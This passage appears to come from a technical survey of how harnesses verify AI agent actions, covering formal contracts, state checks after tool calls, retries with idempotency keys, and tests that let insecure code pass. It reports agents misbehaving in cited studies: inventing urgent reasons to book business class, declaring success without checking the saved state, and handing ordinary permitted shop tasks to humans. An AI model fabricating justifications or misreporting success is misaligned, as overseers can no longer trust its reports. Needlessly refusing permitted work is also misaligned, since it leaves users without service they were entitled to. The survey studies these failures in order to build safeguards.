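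*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reduced this work by having a language model write the first draft. The model drafts a contract (P, Q) for each tool, where P is a condition on the inputs and Q is a condition on the inputs and outputs together. It also uses the company's written policy to draft rules about the order of calls. People then go through the policy clause by clause, correct the draft and add what is missing. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24 rules for an airline, 33 for a shop, and 41 for a collection of file and office tasks.

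Soteria uses the contracts before the agent acts. The agent writes its plan as a small program, and a program verifier called Dafny works out what must be true at each step. After every tool call in the plan, the verifier adds the tool's postcondition to the known facts, Σ. Before the next call, it checks that these facts and the condition g on the current branch of the plan guarantee the tool's precondition:

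Σ ∧ g ⇒ P

The verifier checks the order rules in the same pass. One sample plan looks up a reservation, calculates how long ago the customer booked, and cancels if it was within 24 hours. The airline also requires the agent to confirm that the customer has not yet flown any part of the trip. The plan has no such step, so the verifier rejects it, and the agent has to repair the plan before touching the reservation.

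During the run, a monitor blocks any call that would break a rule and tests the postcondition after each call. If the postcondition is false, the run halts, because the proof assumed that the contract was true. This test is weaker than a state check because the postcondition describes what the tool returns. If the cancellation tool returned a reservation marked "cancelled" while the database still held an active booking, the test would pass. Some of the order rules do require a separate read, such as the rule that the agent must read a file back after writing it.

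Across 207 tasks and four models, Soteria's agents broke no rules, while the best alternative stayed within the rules in 93% of tasks on one benchmark. Soteria's perfect score is little evidence that the rules are complete, because the monitor enforces the same rules that He and colleagues used to count violations. Breaking a requirement that everyone overlooked would not count as a violation. He and colleagues also corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results.

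The share of tasks completed without breaking a rule is more informative. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria's rate was 88.0% on the airline tasks, compared with 56.0% for the best alternative, and 90.4% on the shop tasks, compared with 46.5%. The advantage was much smaller when the team ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini and fewer planning attempts. Soteria then averaged 50.8%, and AgentSpec, which monitors rules but has no verified plan, averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

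The study also has some rare evidence on escalation. Without Soteria, Opus 4.6 often collected everything it needed for a shop task and then failed to act. It transferred 23 tasks to a human when it should have made a change itself. In one, it identified the customer, the order and the product in eleven calls, then handed over an exchange it was allowed to make. With a plan that named the required action, it completed the exchange. A written specification can prevent unnecessary requests for help as well as prompt necessary ones, at least for an agent that hesitates because it is unsure what to do next.

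### Postconditions from the instruction or a manual

A tool's contract can require a transfer to reach the right account, but it can't cover the conditions a particular user sets for that transfer. *RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) derives a new specification from each instruction. One language model turns the instruction into a goal with parameters and constraints, written in the logic programming language Prolog. A stronger model then divides the goal into tool calls, each with a precondition and a postcondition. Before each action, a Prolog program checks whether earlier steps have established the action's precondition, then approves the action, sends it back for revision, requires the user's confirmation or rejects it.

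The paper's own example shows how a condition can get lost in translation. The instruction is to transfer $500 to Alice if the balance exceeds $1,000. The first model records the threshold of 1,000 as a parameter. The second produces two steps:

| Step | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| Check the balance | None | The balance is known |
| Transfer $500 to Alice | The balance is known | The transfer is complete |

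The specification, as printed, omits the threshold, so it would allow the transfer with a balance of $600 if the agent had looked at the balance first. The transfer step also requires the user's confirmation, so a careful user could still stop it. But someone who has stated the condition once may reasonably expect the software to apply it. Batole and colleagues acknowledge more generally that the verifier will enforce a specification that misrepresents what the user wanted.

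RefineAct also never tests its postconditions against the environment state. Once it approves an action, it records the postcondition as an established fact. If the bank then rejected the transfer, "the transfer is complete" would still be on the list, and the agent could declare the task finished. The verifier's record can therefore be wrong, just as the agent's own report can. The postconditions already exist, so a read-only query after each action would fix this.

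Batole and colleagues tested the method on 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools. The share of tasks with a safety failure fell from 77% to 39%, and the average helpfulness score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 3. Some of the gain may come from a better model, since o1 wrote the plans that guided the agent. The paper names o1 as the model behind the agent itself in one place and GPT-4o-mini in another.

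Of the 1,081 actions the agents proposed, 21.4% required the user's confirmation, or about 1.6 per task. No real user took part. The software approved each confirmation automatically, so the experiment does not show whether people would have noticed a bad transfer.

If a company has a written manual, a model can derive a single specification from it to use for every task. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to translate the manual into formal rules and a second to invent example runs and label each as compliant or not. A program compares the rules' verdicts with the labels, and the models revise their work until the verdicts and labels match or the attempts run out. A third model settles disagreements by consulting the manual. In a business travel example, the agent must check the distance before booking anything, may not book flights under 500 km, and must make a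 successful booking before it finishes.

Anand and colleagues note that agreement between the rules and the examples is some evidence that the rules match the manual, but doesn't prove that they capture every requirement. Both models may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way or overlook the same requirement. People find the task hard too. The team also examined SOP-Bench, an existing benchmark of written procedures, and found that its evaluator accepts some incorrect runs because it doesn't check the relevant tool arguments. An invoice check that doesn't cover the amount has the same defect.

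### Checks that a model writes as code

A language model can also write the check directly as a program. Song, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvScaler*, do this on a large scale to train agents. Their system generates a simulated service, fills it with data and invents a task. A model then breaks the task into a list of K conditions and writes a function for each one that takes the final state and returns true or false. The agent's reward is the share of functions that return true:

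reward = (f₁(S_final) + f₂(S_final) + … + f_K(S_final)) / K

Song and colleagues produced 191 simulated services and about 7,000 tasks this way. They split each task into small conditions partly because short functions are easier for models to write. The same reason applies to checks on a working agent.

Averaging suits training because it rewards partial progress, but it would be a bad trigger for asking a person. Suppose four functions checked the invoice's existence, number, amount and uniqueness. An agent that entered the invoice twice would pass three of them and score 0.75, although the company might now pay the bill twice. A harness that decides whether to escalate has to treat a single false result as a failure, as ThinkingBox does by multiplying its checks. The functions also receive only the final state, so they can test a frame condition only if the model has written the original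 values into the code.

The evidence that the generated functions are correct is indirect. On a sample of 50 tasks, larger models generally scored higher, from 37.5 for the smallest Qwen3 model without reasoning to 67.1 for the largest one. That pattern suggests the functions measure something real on average, but it could appear even if a fair number were wrong. Some faulty functions may do little harm in training, where thousands of tasks contribute to the result, but in a working system one faulty function can raise the same false alarm every day.

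If the same model carries out the task and writes the check, one misunderstanding can make both wrong. An agent that takes "next Friday" to mean the wrong date will book that date and then write a function that confirms it. A second model, or a person who approves the postcondition before the agent starts, offers some protection.

Software can also infer postconditions from past runs. Daikon, a tool for ordinary programs that Michael Ernst and colleagues introduced in 1999, records the values of variables over many runs and lists the conditions that held every time. Applied to invoices, this method might find that each successful entry adds one row and changes one total, conditions that a person writing the checks could easily forget. But it would also list conditions that held only by coincidence. If every recorded invoice was below €5,000, the first larger one would raise a false alarm.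 And if the agent made the same mistake in every recorded run, the mistake would become part of the expected state.

### When the requested state is the wrong outcome

All these methods tend to describe one good ending, in which the agent has done what the user asked. Sometimes the agent should leave the requested state unreached. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, handles this by scoring each run twice. Let s be the final state and ξ the record of the run, including every call and every change:

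goal reached = [φ(s) = 1]

run correct = [α(s, ξ) = 1 ∧ ψ(ξ) = 1]

Here φ is the postcondition for the requested state, α specifies which endings the task's policy allows, and ψ indicates whether the agent acted safely along the way.

Suppose a user asks an agent to raise the amount of an invoice from €1,200 to €1,250, but only if nobody has edited the invoice in the meantime. The database gives each row a version number, and the agent reads version 7. Before the agent writes, a colleague corrects the amount to €1,180, which creates version 8. The two scores can then differ:

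| | Amount is €1,250 | Amount is not €1,250 |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | Nobody had edited the invoice, and the agent changed it | A colleague had edited it, so the agent left it alone and said so |
| **Incorrect** | The agent overwrote the colleague's correction | Nobody had edited it, but the agent gave up |

A harness that checked only φ would find an amount of €1,180, treat the update as failed and perhaps retry it. A retry that first fetched the new version number would overwrite the colleague's correction, and the check would then pass. In Wang's second example, someone has revoked the authorization for an action. The agent should then refuse or escalate, even if the tool would still allow the change.

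In both cases the person has knowledge or authority that the agent lacks. Someone has to decide which amount is right after a version conflict, and someone with authority has to decide whether to restore a revoked permission. The specification should therefore name these outcomes in advance and give each its own postcondition. For the version conflict, the row should be exactly as the colleague left it, and the user should know that the update did not happen.

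Wang tested agents running on Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, changing only what their tools revealed and enforced. When data or permissions changed midway through a task, stronger safeguards in the tools, such as rejecting a write based on an old version, reduced unsafe changes by 50 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31 to 68). Wang counted a safe stop as correct when the policy required one.

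In a separate test, Wang gave the agents false reports about the outcome. Letting them check the postcondition reduced wrong final claims by 35 points for Qwen and 48 points for DeepSeek, but made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose claims were already cautious. Wang injected synthetic faults, so these figures measure the safeguards' effect when a fault occurs, not how often faults occur in practice.

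Some of the other systems allow for more than one ending. Soteria's contract for cancellations requires the reservation to end up cancelled, or unchanged if the rules don't permit cancellation. Without that condition, the postcondition would pass an agent that did nothing, even when the rules permitted cancellation. In one of Soteria's sample plans, a cancellation that cannot proceed leads to a final step called "escalate", so the plan includes the handover to a person from the start.

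The travel example in Mentor is stricter, since its formula requires a successful train or flight booking before the agent may finish. Read literally, this gives the agent no permitted way to stop if every seat is taken. The agent might keep trying or look for a booking that satisfies the formula but doesn't suit the traveller. Adding "or the agent has told the traveller that no permitted booking is available" would let the agent stop without a booking, provided that the harness also checked that this was true.

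### What a predicate cannot express

Other requirements can't be written as formulas at all. Suppose the agent has to remind a customer who has paid on time for ten years about an unpaid invoice. A program can check that the agent sent exactly one message, to the address on file, with the right invoice number and amount, but not whether the message is courteous enough for that customer. The email rules in Soteria's specification for office tasks, such as requiring a non-empty subject line and an @ in each recipient's address, are useful, but a rude message can satisfy them.

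One option is to have a model decide the part that needs judgement and pass its answer to a formal rule. In Mentor's travel example, business class is allowed only if the reason is urgent and no economy seat is available. No formula defines "urgent", so a language model reads the conversation and labels the reason as urgent or not, and the rule then permits or forbids the booking. Anand and colleagues report that agents without this safeguard often invented an urgent reason to book business class. If the labelling model accepts an invented reason, the formal rule will permit the booking.

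A second option is to limit the model's judgement with conditions that a program can check. In one of Soteria's sample plans, a model chooses flights for a group, and a program then checks that the model selected at least one flight and that every selected flight has enough seats for everyone. The model may still pick an inconvenient departure time.

When a model decides the whole verdict, it may give different answers for the same state, while a predicate always gives the same one. A false predicate also identifies the discrepancy, such as two rows where there should be one, so a person can act on it at once. A verdict that a message "seems too harsh" is an opinion the person has to evaluate first. Models can also respond to the wrong features of a text, as Advani's judges did with confident wording.

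He et al. provide a rough measure of what can go wrong. As one alternative to Soteria, they had a model read the full policy and judge each proposed action before it ran. Violations remained in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, with between 11 and 34 in each. Five of the twelve had at least as many violations as with no judge. The judge was the same model as the agent, with little reasoning effort, so a stronger one might do better. But a program could check these rules exactly. Tone and suitability usually have no exact answer to compare the judge's verdict with, so its errors are harder to count.

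For the payment reminder, the harness can run the exact checks on the draft and have a person judge the tone. Both have to happen before the email is sent, because checking afterwards can't undo a rude message.

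## Reading the state after the action

To test a postcondition, the harness needs to read the environment's state after the action. Agents mostly act on files, pages and windows, database rows, and online services through their programming interfaces (APIs). Reading each of these can settle some questions but not others.

| What the harness reads | What a match establishes | What it leaves open |
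|---|---|---|
| A file's checksum, or its differences from the old version | The file has exactly these contents | Whether the program that uses the file has loaded them |
| A page or screenshot from before and after a click | The visible interface changed as expected | Whether the change reached the disk or the server |
| A database row, looked up by its key | This row held these values at that moment | Duplicates under other keys, and later changes |
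| The answer to a fresh API query | The service now reports this state | Whether other systems agree, and whether an earlier request is still on its way |

### Files

A checksum is a short value that a program computes from every byte of a file. Two different files practically never share the same SHA-256 checksum, so checksums work well for verifying copies and moves. The harness computes the source file's checksum before the move and compares it with the destination file's checksum afterwards. Checksums also make frame conditions easy to check. The harness can record the checksum of every file in a folder before the agent starts and compare them with the folder's contents at the end. Any change or deletion that the task didn't call for is a side effect.

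For an edit, nobody knows the right checksum in advance, because computing it requires the finished file. A diff, which lists the lines that differ between the old and new versions, is more useful. If the agent had to raise a web server's time limit from 30 to 60 seconds, the harness can require that the diff show a change to the time limit line and no other. But the server may still be using the 30-second limit, because many programs read their settings only when they start. To confirm that the longer limit is in effect, the check has to query the running server.

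The screen can also show changes that were never saved to disk, such as text in an editor window, so an agent has to read the file to confirm that they were saved. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) compares agents that click through programs with agents that type commands. In several runs, the clicking agents went through a plausible series of steps and declared success without checking the exported file or the saved state.

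The check also has to read from the right place. *Aegis* (Song, Su et al., 2025) sorted 142 failed agent runs by cause, and one category is an agent's mistaken belief about its current position in the environment. In a file task, the agent could be in the wrong folder without knowing it. If it writes to `report.txt` and then reads `report.txt`, both commands use the same wrong folder and the check passes. The harness can avoid this by reading from a full path taken from the task.

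### Pages and screenshots

On web pages and in many desktop programs, software can read the buttons, fields and dialogs as a list instead of a picture. AutoControl's *Declarative Action Postconditions*, the documentation of a library for automating graphical programs, gives an example in which a dialog named "Saved" should appear and the Submit button should become inactive. The library compares the list of elements after the action with the list from before it. The dialog counts only if it is new, so a "Saved" message left over from an earlier step cannot satisfy the check.

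Agents that see only screenshots usually check an action by showing a vision-language model the screenshots from before and after it and asking whether the action worked. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents*, measured how often such a checker is right. They labelled its judgements by hand, step by step, on tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a Linux desktop benchmark. With GUI-Owl-32B, 80.39% of the judgements were correct. At that rate, a ten-step task would contain about two wrong judgements on average.

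Ma and colleagues traced 61 of 223 failed runs to the checker. In 43 of them, it misidentified what had changed on the screen. In the other 18, it identified the change correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. Spreadsheets were especially hard, with the checker responsible for 23 of the 37 failures in LibreOffice Calc, where a decisive change may affect one cell among hundreds.

Their remedy separates finding the changes from judging them. A program subtracts one screenshot from the other, pixel by pixel, and draws a numbered box around each area that differs. The model then describes each box and discards irrelevant changes, such as the clock advancing a minute. At this stage the model is given the location of the click but not its purpose, so that it describes what happened rather than what should have happened. A second call receives the purpose of the action and the remaining boxes, and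 judges whether the action succeeded.

This raised the accuracy of the judgements to 87.50% and cut the failures caused by the checker to 27 of 199. Across four models, the agents' completion rate on OSWorld-Verified tasks rose by an average of 5.94 percentage points, and each task took 15.8% longer. The accuracy figure combines misses with false alarms, so it doesn't show how often such a checker would interrupt a person unnecessarily.

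Some actions, such as choosing a colour before drawing, change nothing visible. The second call's instructions give this example and tell the model to assume in such cases that the click worked. The model can answer with success or one of two kinds of failure, but not "unknown". The step checker in *EchoPath* (2026), which also compares screenshots, has four outcomes: succeeded, progressed, pending and blocked. "Pending" means the operation still seems to be settling. The checker's instructions also forbid inferring success from indirect signs, such as a running application, and for text edits they tell it to check for stale text and markers of unsaved changes.

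An agent can read the screen correctly and still be wrong about whether its action succeeded. Some web pages display a new value before sending it to the server, so the page can look right even when the server has rejected the change. Reloading the page before the check removes most of this risk.

### Database rows and API queries

A key is a value that identifies one row, such as an invoice's ID. A lookup by key returns that row or nothing, and the harness can compare the row with the postcondition field by field. A duplicate would have its own key, so the lookup would miss it, and the harness still needs to count the matching rows to detect it.

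The result of a read also depends on where it is made. Databases group changes into transactions, which take effect together when they commit. A read from inside an unfinished transaction can return a row that disappears if the transaction fails. A read from a replica, a copy of the database that shares the load, can miss a row that is already in the main database.

With an online service, the harness usually can't see the database. The response to the original call describes how the service handled that call, perhaps before it had finished the work. A fresh query can return the current record, but even within one service, some queries are less reliable than others. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested agents on Limbo, a set of six simulated services. Its ticket system has a list of recent tickets that is always up to date and a search that runs 120 seconds behind, so an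 agent that searches for the ticket it has just created will not find it. Some interfaces also silently ignore part of a query, so the answer covers the wrong records.

### Four ways the response and the effect come apart

Mansoor and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure in which the response misrepresents the effect. They look different to a check that runs straight after the action:

| Failure | What happened | What an immediate read returns |
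|---|---|---|
| Timeout after dispatch | The server received the request and may have carried it out, but the agent got no answer | The effect, if the server has finished |
| Delayed visibility | The action worked | Possibly the old state |
| Partial success | The server applied only some of the changes, perhaps with a success code | Some of the expected values |
| Conflict with another writer | Somebody else changed the record first, so the action failed | The other writer's version |

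Delayed visibility comes from eventual consistency. A large service keeps copies of its data on several machines and passes each change from one to the next, because making every reader wait for all the machines to update would be slow. If no further changes arrive, the copies end up the same. Until then, the result of a query depends on which machine handles it.

The right response depends on the failure. If the booking exists despite a timeout, the agent can carry on. After a partial success, it should complete only the missing part, since repeating the whole action would duplicate the rest. A conflict is more likely to need a person's help, as with the invoice that a colleague had corrected.

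Li adds two cases that are harder to check. In a late commit, the request takes effect after the agent has given up on it. In a redelivery, the network delivers one request twice and the agent receives an ordinary success response. A harness that reads the state only after errors would miss the second copy. Counting the copies after every write would find it, though a duplicate email would already have been sent.

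### Why a check may have to return "unknown"

Suppose an agent tries to book a room, the request times out, and a query finds no booking. It is tempting to call the postcondition false and book again. But as Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, point out, three situations fit this observation. They work out how many effects, or in this case bookings, there will be in the end:

| What happened to the first request | Repeat it with the same idempotency key | Repeat it with a new key or none | Do not repeat it |
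|---|---|---|---|
| It failed and will never take effect | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| It is still running and will succeed | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| It succeeded, but the query cannot see it yet | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The query returns "not found" in all three. Let W be the set of situations consistent with everything the agent has observed. Liu and colleagues consider a retry justified under this rule:

retry justified = [a valid key protects the retry] ∨ [in every w ∈ W, the first attempt has ended and had no effect]

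A state check should return false on "not found" only if the first request can no longer take effect and the query would have shown any effect it had. Otherwise, the check should return unknown. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) likewise holds that a negative read does not justify repeating a request without a key while the earlier one may still commit.

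Li proves that more reads cannot always remove the uncertainty. A method that decides by reading the state, and always completes the task within a time T if the first request was lost, must resend a lost request before T has passed. But the first request may only be slow, and take effect after more than T + λ, where λ is the delay before a change becomes visible. Until then, every read returns the same result as if the request had been lost, so the method resends it and both requests take effect. Reading can ensure exactly one effect only if the service guarantees that a request will finish within some time Δ. The agent can then wait for Δ + λ before reading.

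The experiments on Limbo, which cover 25,930 runs with nine recent models, support this. The six strongest models caused duplicates in 0.5% of runs when a request had taken effect and only the response was lost, because they read the state before retrying. They caused duplicates in 56% of runs when the request was still in progress.

In 123 of the late-commit runs, the agent waited at least a minute before repeating the request, and every run still ended with a duplicate. The agents had usually waited for the query's documented delay, starting when the error arrived. In Limbo, for example, a late email goes out 90 seconds after the agent sends the request, and the search of sent mail runs 120 seconds behind, so the email becomes visible 210 seconds after the request. If the error arrived at 30 seconds, an agent that waited another 120 would search at 150 seconds, find nothing and send the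 email again.

A query that returns out-of-date state can be worse than no query. When agents read the state after a lost answer and before repeating the request, duplicates occurred in 13.4% of runs if the query lagged and 0.8% if it was up to date. Across all faults in which the write took effect, duplicates were less common for writes the agents could not read back (13%) than for writes they could (28% to 31%), because agents without a query mostly asked a human operator.

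Sometimes the outcome is unknown because it doesn't exist yet. *FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) simulates an online shop whose payment processor, ledger, order system and bank feed are updated by messages that can arrive late, twice or never. In one case, a payment starts at second 10 and settles at second 300, but the messages reporting the settlement to the processor's status page and the order system get lost. The agent takes over at second 120 and has to ship the goods by second 600. It can bypass the messages with a special query that reads the true record, but the query returns "unknown" until the payment settles. If the agent takes this to mean "not paid" and charges the customer under a new key, the customer will be charged twice. It can still ship in time if it waits and queries again.

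Sharma compared nine hand-written programs on 321 such tasks. One waited for the special query to return a final status before taking any irreversible step, and it got 85.4% right. Another shipped at the first sign of a payment and got 65.7% right. On a smaller set of tasks, language models matched the more careful program's accuracy but lost about twice as much money.

### Testing verify-before-retry

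Mansoor and colleagues tested a read before each retry in simpler conditions. All the agents ran on Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, at the setting with the least randomness, and worked on the customer and invoice tasks described earlier at three levels of faults. The probability of a timeout after dispatch was 35% at the high level and 5% at the low level. The corresponding figures were 25% and 5% for delayed visibility, 15% and 3% for partial success, and 10% and 2% for a conflict. Each method ran 25 times for each task and fault level, with the same sequence of faults for both methods.

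| Task | Faults | Success, blind retry | Success, wrapper | Duplicates, blind retry | Duplicates, wrapper | p for duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% | 0.0502 |
| Customer | Medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% | 0.0622 |
| Customer | High | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% | 0.0005 |
| Invoice | Low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% | 0.0040 |
| Invoice | Medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% | 0.0157 |
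| Invoice | High | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% | 0.0002 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good. According to the paper's summary, the reduction in duplicates is significant in all settings, but two of the six comparisons do not meet the usual threshold of 0.05. Duplicates fell in all six comparisons, and fell most where faults are most common, which is better evidence than any single row. The gain in success is significant only for customers at high faults, where 9 more of the 25 runs succeeded.

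The comparison also favours the wrapper because the other agent was instructed to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys, which made it worse than a reasonably careful agent. The wrapper added both reads and keys, and the main results don't separate their effects.

A second experiment, on customer activation with a medium level of faults, added an agent that checked the state but never retried. It succeeded in about 80% of runs, compared with about 72% for checking and then retrying and about 58% for blind retrying. Mansoor and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit came from the check, and that a retry gives faults another chance to occur. Reporting a failure did no worse here than retrying, which is encouraging for designs that would refer failures to a person.

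The two experiments seem to have measured success differently. The duplicate rates in the three versions were 20%, 28% and 42%, and each adds up to 100% with the success rate, so a run apparently counted as a success exactly when it had no duplicate. In the main experiment, the wrapper had 100% success and 20% duplicates, so a run with a duplicate could still count as a success. Mansoor and colleagues warn that the two experiments' rates are not comparable because their configurations differed.

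Tracing the printed algorithm turns up further problems besides its trust in success responses. The experiments allowed one retry, so the loop runs once:

1. The wrapper sends the request.
2. If the response is ambiguous, the wrapper waits and reads the state.
3. If the postcondition is true, it returns success.
4. If the outcome is unknown, the loop ends and the wrapper returns failure.
5. If the postcondition is false, the wrapper sends the request again. The loop then ends before the wrapper has looked at the new response, so it returns failure even if the retry worked.

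The last step is probably a misprint, because the high success rates would be hard to explain otherwise. Step 4 is a more serious weakness. "Failed" and "could not find out" call for different reactions, and an agent that receives a plain failure may retry and create the duplicate that the wrapper was supposed to prevent. A third return value, with the time of the request and the results of the reads, would give the harness information to show a person when asking for help. Mansoor and colleagues mention human intervention as an option for future work.

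With stronger models, the wrapper adds little. Li tested a version of it on four models and counted the runs with faults in which every required effect happened and none happened twice:

| Model | Without the wrapper | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 79% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 73% |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 59% | 62% |

The stronger models mostly read the state before retrying even without the wrapper, and when a commit was late, the wrapper read the state too early, as the models did. The instructions may have encouraged the models to check before retrying, since they asked for every action to happen exactly once. Without that instruction, duplicates after faults that a read could resolve rose from 12% to 22%. A harness that retried automatically without reading the state did far more harm, reducing the average from 72% to 50%, because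 it had repeated the request before the model learned of the problem.

### Idempotency keys and their limits

An idempotency key solves the late-commit problem, because the slow original and the retry carry the same key and the service acts only on whichever arrives first. Mansoor and colleagues build their key from four items:

k = hash(agent, type of action, contents, time interval)

Including the time interval in the key lets the agent make the same payment again next month without the service dropping it as a repeat. But two identical payments within one interval would get the same key, so the service would drop the second even if the person wanted both. If the harness computed the key again for a retry in the next interval, the key would change and the service would treat the retry as a new payment. It is safer to compute the key once and store it with the request.

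In Limbo, only two of the eleven kinds of write that needed a key accepted one. When Li changed the services so that all eleven accepted keys, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Agents repeated a late request under its original key 432 times without causing a duplicate. The duplicates came from requests that had no key on the first attempt or were retried with a new one.

Models don't always reuse the right key. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna a timed-out request with its valid key and a second key that was invalid for that request. Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the second was labeled an "alternative key string", but in only 10 when it was labeled a "candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time. A harness that attaches the key itself doesn't depend on the model's choice.

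Services also delete old keys. Under RetryBench's rules, keys last 24 hours. If the agent asks a person whether to repeat a payment and the answer comes two days later, the old key no longer prevents a duplicate payment, so the harness has to confirm in some other way that the first payment failed.

If a service doesn't accept keys, the main alternative is to wait before reading the state. In Limbo, when late requests always took effect after 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds gave the right result in 99% of runs. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour gave the right result in 84% of runs, and the average run took about 50 simulated minutes. When the harness attached a key to every write, 94% of runs gave the right result in a minute and a half. But a key only limits how often the action takes effect, so the harness still needs the state check to confirm that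 the invoice has the right amount.

### Reading by a separate route

If the component that carried out the action also reads the state afterward, one fault can affect both the action and the reading. This can happen when an agent is working in the wrong folder, when a page displays a value the server has rejected, or when a tool updates its local copy of a record, fails to send the change, and then answers the next query from that copy.

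In the simulated shop in *FinalityBench*, a check that reads only the payment processor can pass while the accounts are wrong. The processor stores one status per payment, so its record stays correct when a second "settled" message arrives. The ledger adds an entry for every message, so it records the payment twice. A check has to compare the processor with the ledger or the bank feed to find the duplicate.

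Reading the state through a separate route can also be less reliable. Limbo's ticket search uses a different index from the ticket list, but that index runs two minutes behind. In FinalityBench, an agent that trusts the processor is penalized in four of the nine kinds of task, and one that trusts the ledger or the bank feed is penalized in three. The best reading comes from the system that holds the authoritative record, through a query that doesn't reuse the writing tool's stored copies, paths or IDs. If two good sources disagree, the harness has found a problem it would have missed by reading only one, and a person may have to decide which source to correct.

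### Between the check and the next use

A state check shows only what was true when the harness read the state. Suppose the harness confirms a room booking at 9:00, an administrator moves the booking at 9:03, and the agent sends the invitations at 9:05. The invitations name the wrong room, although the check was correct. Security engineers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use problem. If the agent asks a person a question after the check, hours can pass before it acts, so the harness should read the state again when the answer arrives.

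A second read shortens the gap between the check and the write but doesn't close it. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* with sixteen operations on a PostgreSQL database, such as restarting a job or granting someone a role. They forced another writer's change into that gap. Reading before writing produced unsafe writes in 45.5% of cases, the same rate as not checking at all. That rate reflects how many of the scripted changes were harmful, and such collisions would be much rarer in ordinary use.

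The remedy is to put the condition into the write. One of the operations releases a snapshot of data for use, provided that it has passed validation. In simplified form, the command would be:

`UPDATE snapshots SET promoted = true WHERE id = 8 AND validation = 'passed' AND promoted = false`

The database tests the conditions and makes the change in one step, so nobody can change the data in between. If a condition no longer holds, the command changes no rows, which signals the harness to check the state again. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, this method produced no unsafe writes as long as the conditions covered the danger.

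A simpler safeguard allows a write only if the row's version number hasn't changed since the agent read it. This also prevented the unsafe writes, but it blocked 80% of the changes that would have been harmless, because a new note in the row raises the version just as a failed validation does. The explicit conditions blocked none of these harmless changes. If every blocked write led to a question, the version check would interrupt people unnecessarily far more often than the explicit conditions would.

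The version number has to come from the harness's own record of the read. When the model supplied it, 4.9% of the decisions led to unsafe writes. In 43.7% of its proposals, the small model Phi-4-mini gave a different number from the one it was shown, and sometimes the wrong number happened to match the row's new version.

Conditions inside the write protect only against hazards that somebody has listed. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards outside the listed conditions, and all five got through. A single command also can't test a condition in another company's system, and an email can't carry a condition at all. For the room invitations, the harness can at best read the calendar immediately before sending.

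## Wrong results that pass the check

A harness can read the right record at the right time and still pass a wrong result, because the check verifies only what the postcondition covers. These errors are hard to count because the check doesn't flag them. Researchers usually find them by applying a stricter test to results that passed the first one, so their figures depend on how good the stricter test is.

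### Tests that leave out a requirement

Coding agents rely on tests that run the new code on sample inputs and compare its output with the expected output. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) looked for code that passed such tests but was insecure. They took 150 Python tasks from two public collections. In 85, the agent had to write a secure version of insecure code, and in the other 65 it had to repair a real vulnerability from an open-source project. Seven agent frameworks, all running on GPT-4o-mini, attempted every task, producing 1,030 usable runs.

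The code from each run went through four levels of checking:

- L0: the code parses without syntax errors.
- L1: it passes the available functional checks, including any tests.
- L2: Bandit, a security scanner for Python, finds no severe problem.
- L3: a risk score stays below 15. The score rises when, for example, input from a user can reach a dangerous command.

A possible silent failure is a run that passes the first two levels and fails at least one of the others:

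candidate = (L0 ∧ L1) ∧ (¬L2 ∨ ¬L3)

This gave 252 candidates. Bai and colleagues reviewed them by hand, confirmed 170 and rejected 82.

In one task, code built a shell command from outside input, which could let an attacker add their own commands. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but kept the unsafe call. Although the task was about hostile input, the tests all passed because their postcondition checked only that the output was correct for harmless inputs.

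In 82 of the 170 confirmed failures, the agent left out a protection the task called for. In 36, it added one that an attacker could bypass. In the remaining 52, the repair created a new weakness, and 32 of these were in configuration, such as settings files the agent had created during the repair. Tests of the repaired function would probably never check those files. A frame condition on the whole project, which states what the repair must leave unchanged, would at least have shown that the files were new.

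Four of the frameworks divide the work among several model roles, often including a reviewer. The reviewer rarely flagged the problem in the confirmed cases. This is weaker evidence against reviewers than it seems, because the confirmed cases exclude any problem that a reviewer caught and had corrected.

The 170 failures also can't be used to estimate a failure rate for coding agents in general, because every task concerned security, the team aimed its later rounds of sampling at patterns it had already seen, and GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024. The study does show that a test suite can pass when the main purpose of the task is unmet.

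Adding the security scan to the postcondition could catch these wrong results, but about a third of the flagged runs were false alarms. If every flag led to a question, about a third of the questions would be unnecessary. Bai and colleagues chose their threshold knowing that someone would review each flag, so a stricter one might reduce false alarms, though it would also miss more real problems.

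### Harm in records that nobody reads

An action can also change parts of the system that the check never reads. Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *World of Workflows* using ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage equipment, support requests and staff accounts. Their test system has more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows, which are small programs that start automatically when certain records change. Agents act through 108 tools and normally see only what each tool returns.

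In one example, an agent has to assign two pieces of equipment, D and E, to a user. Both require clearance level 4, and nobody may receive equipment above their own level. The user has level 4 and already holds A, B and C. The first assignment sets off two workflows:

| What happens | User's clearance | Equipment held |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent acts | 4 | A, B, C |
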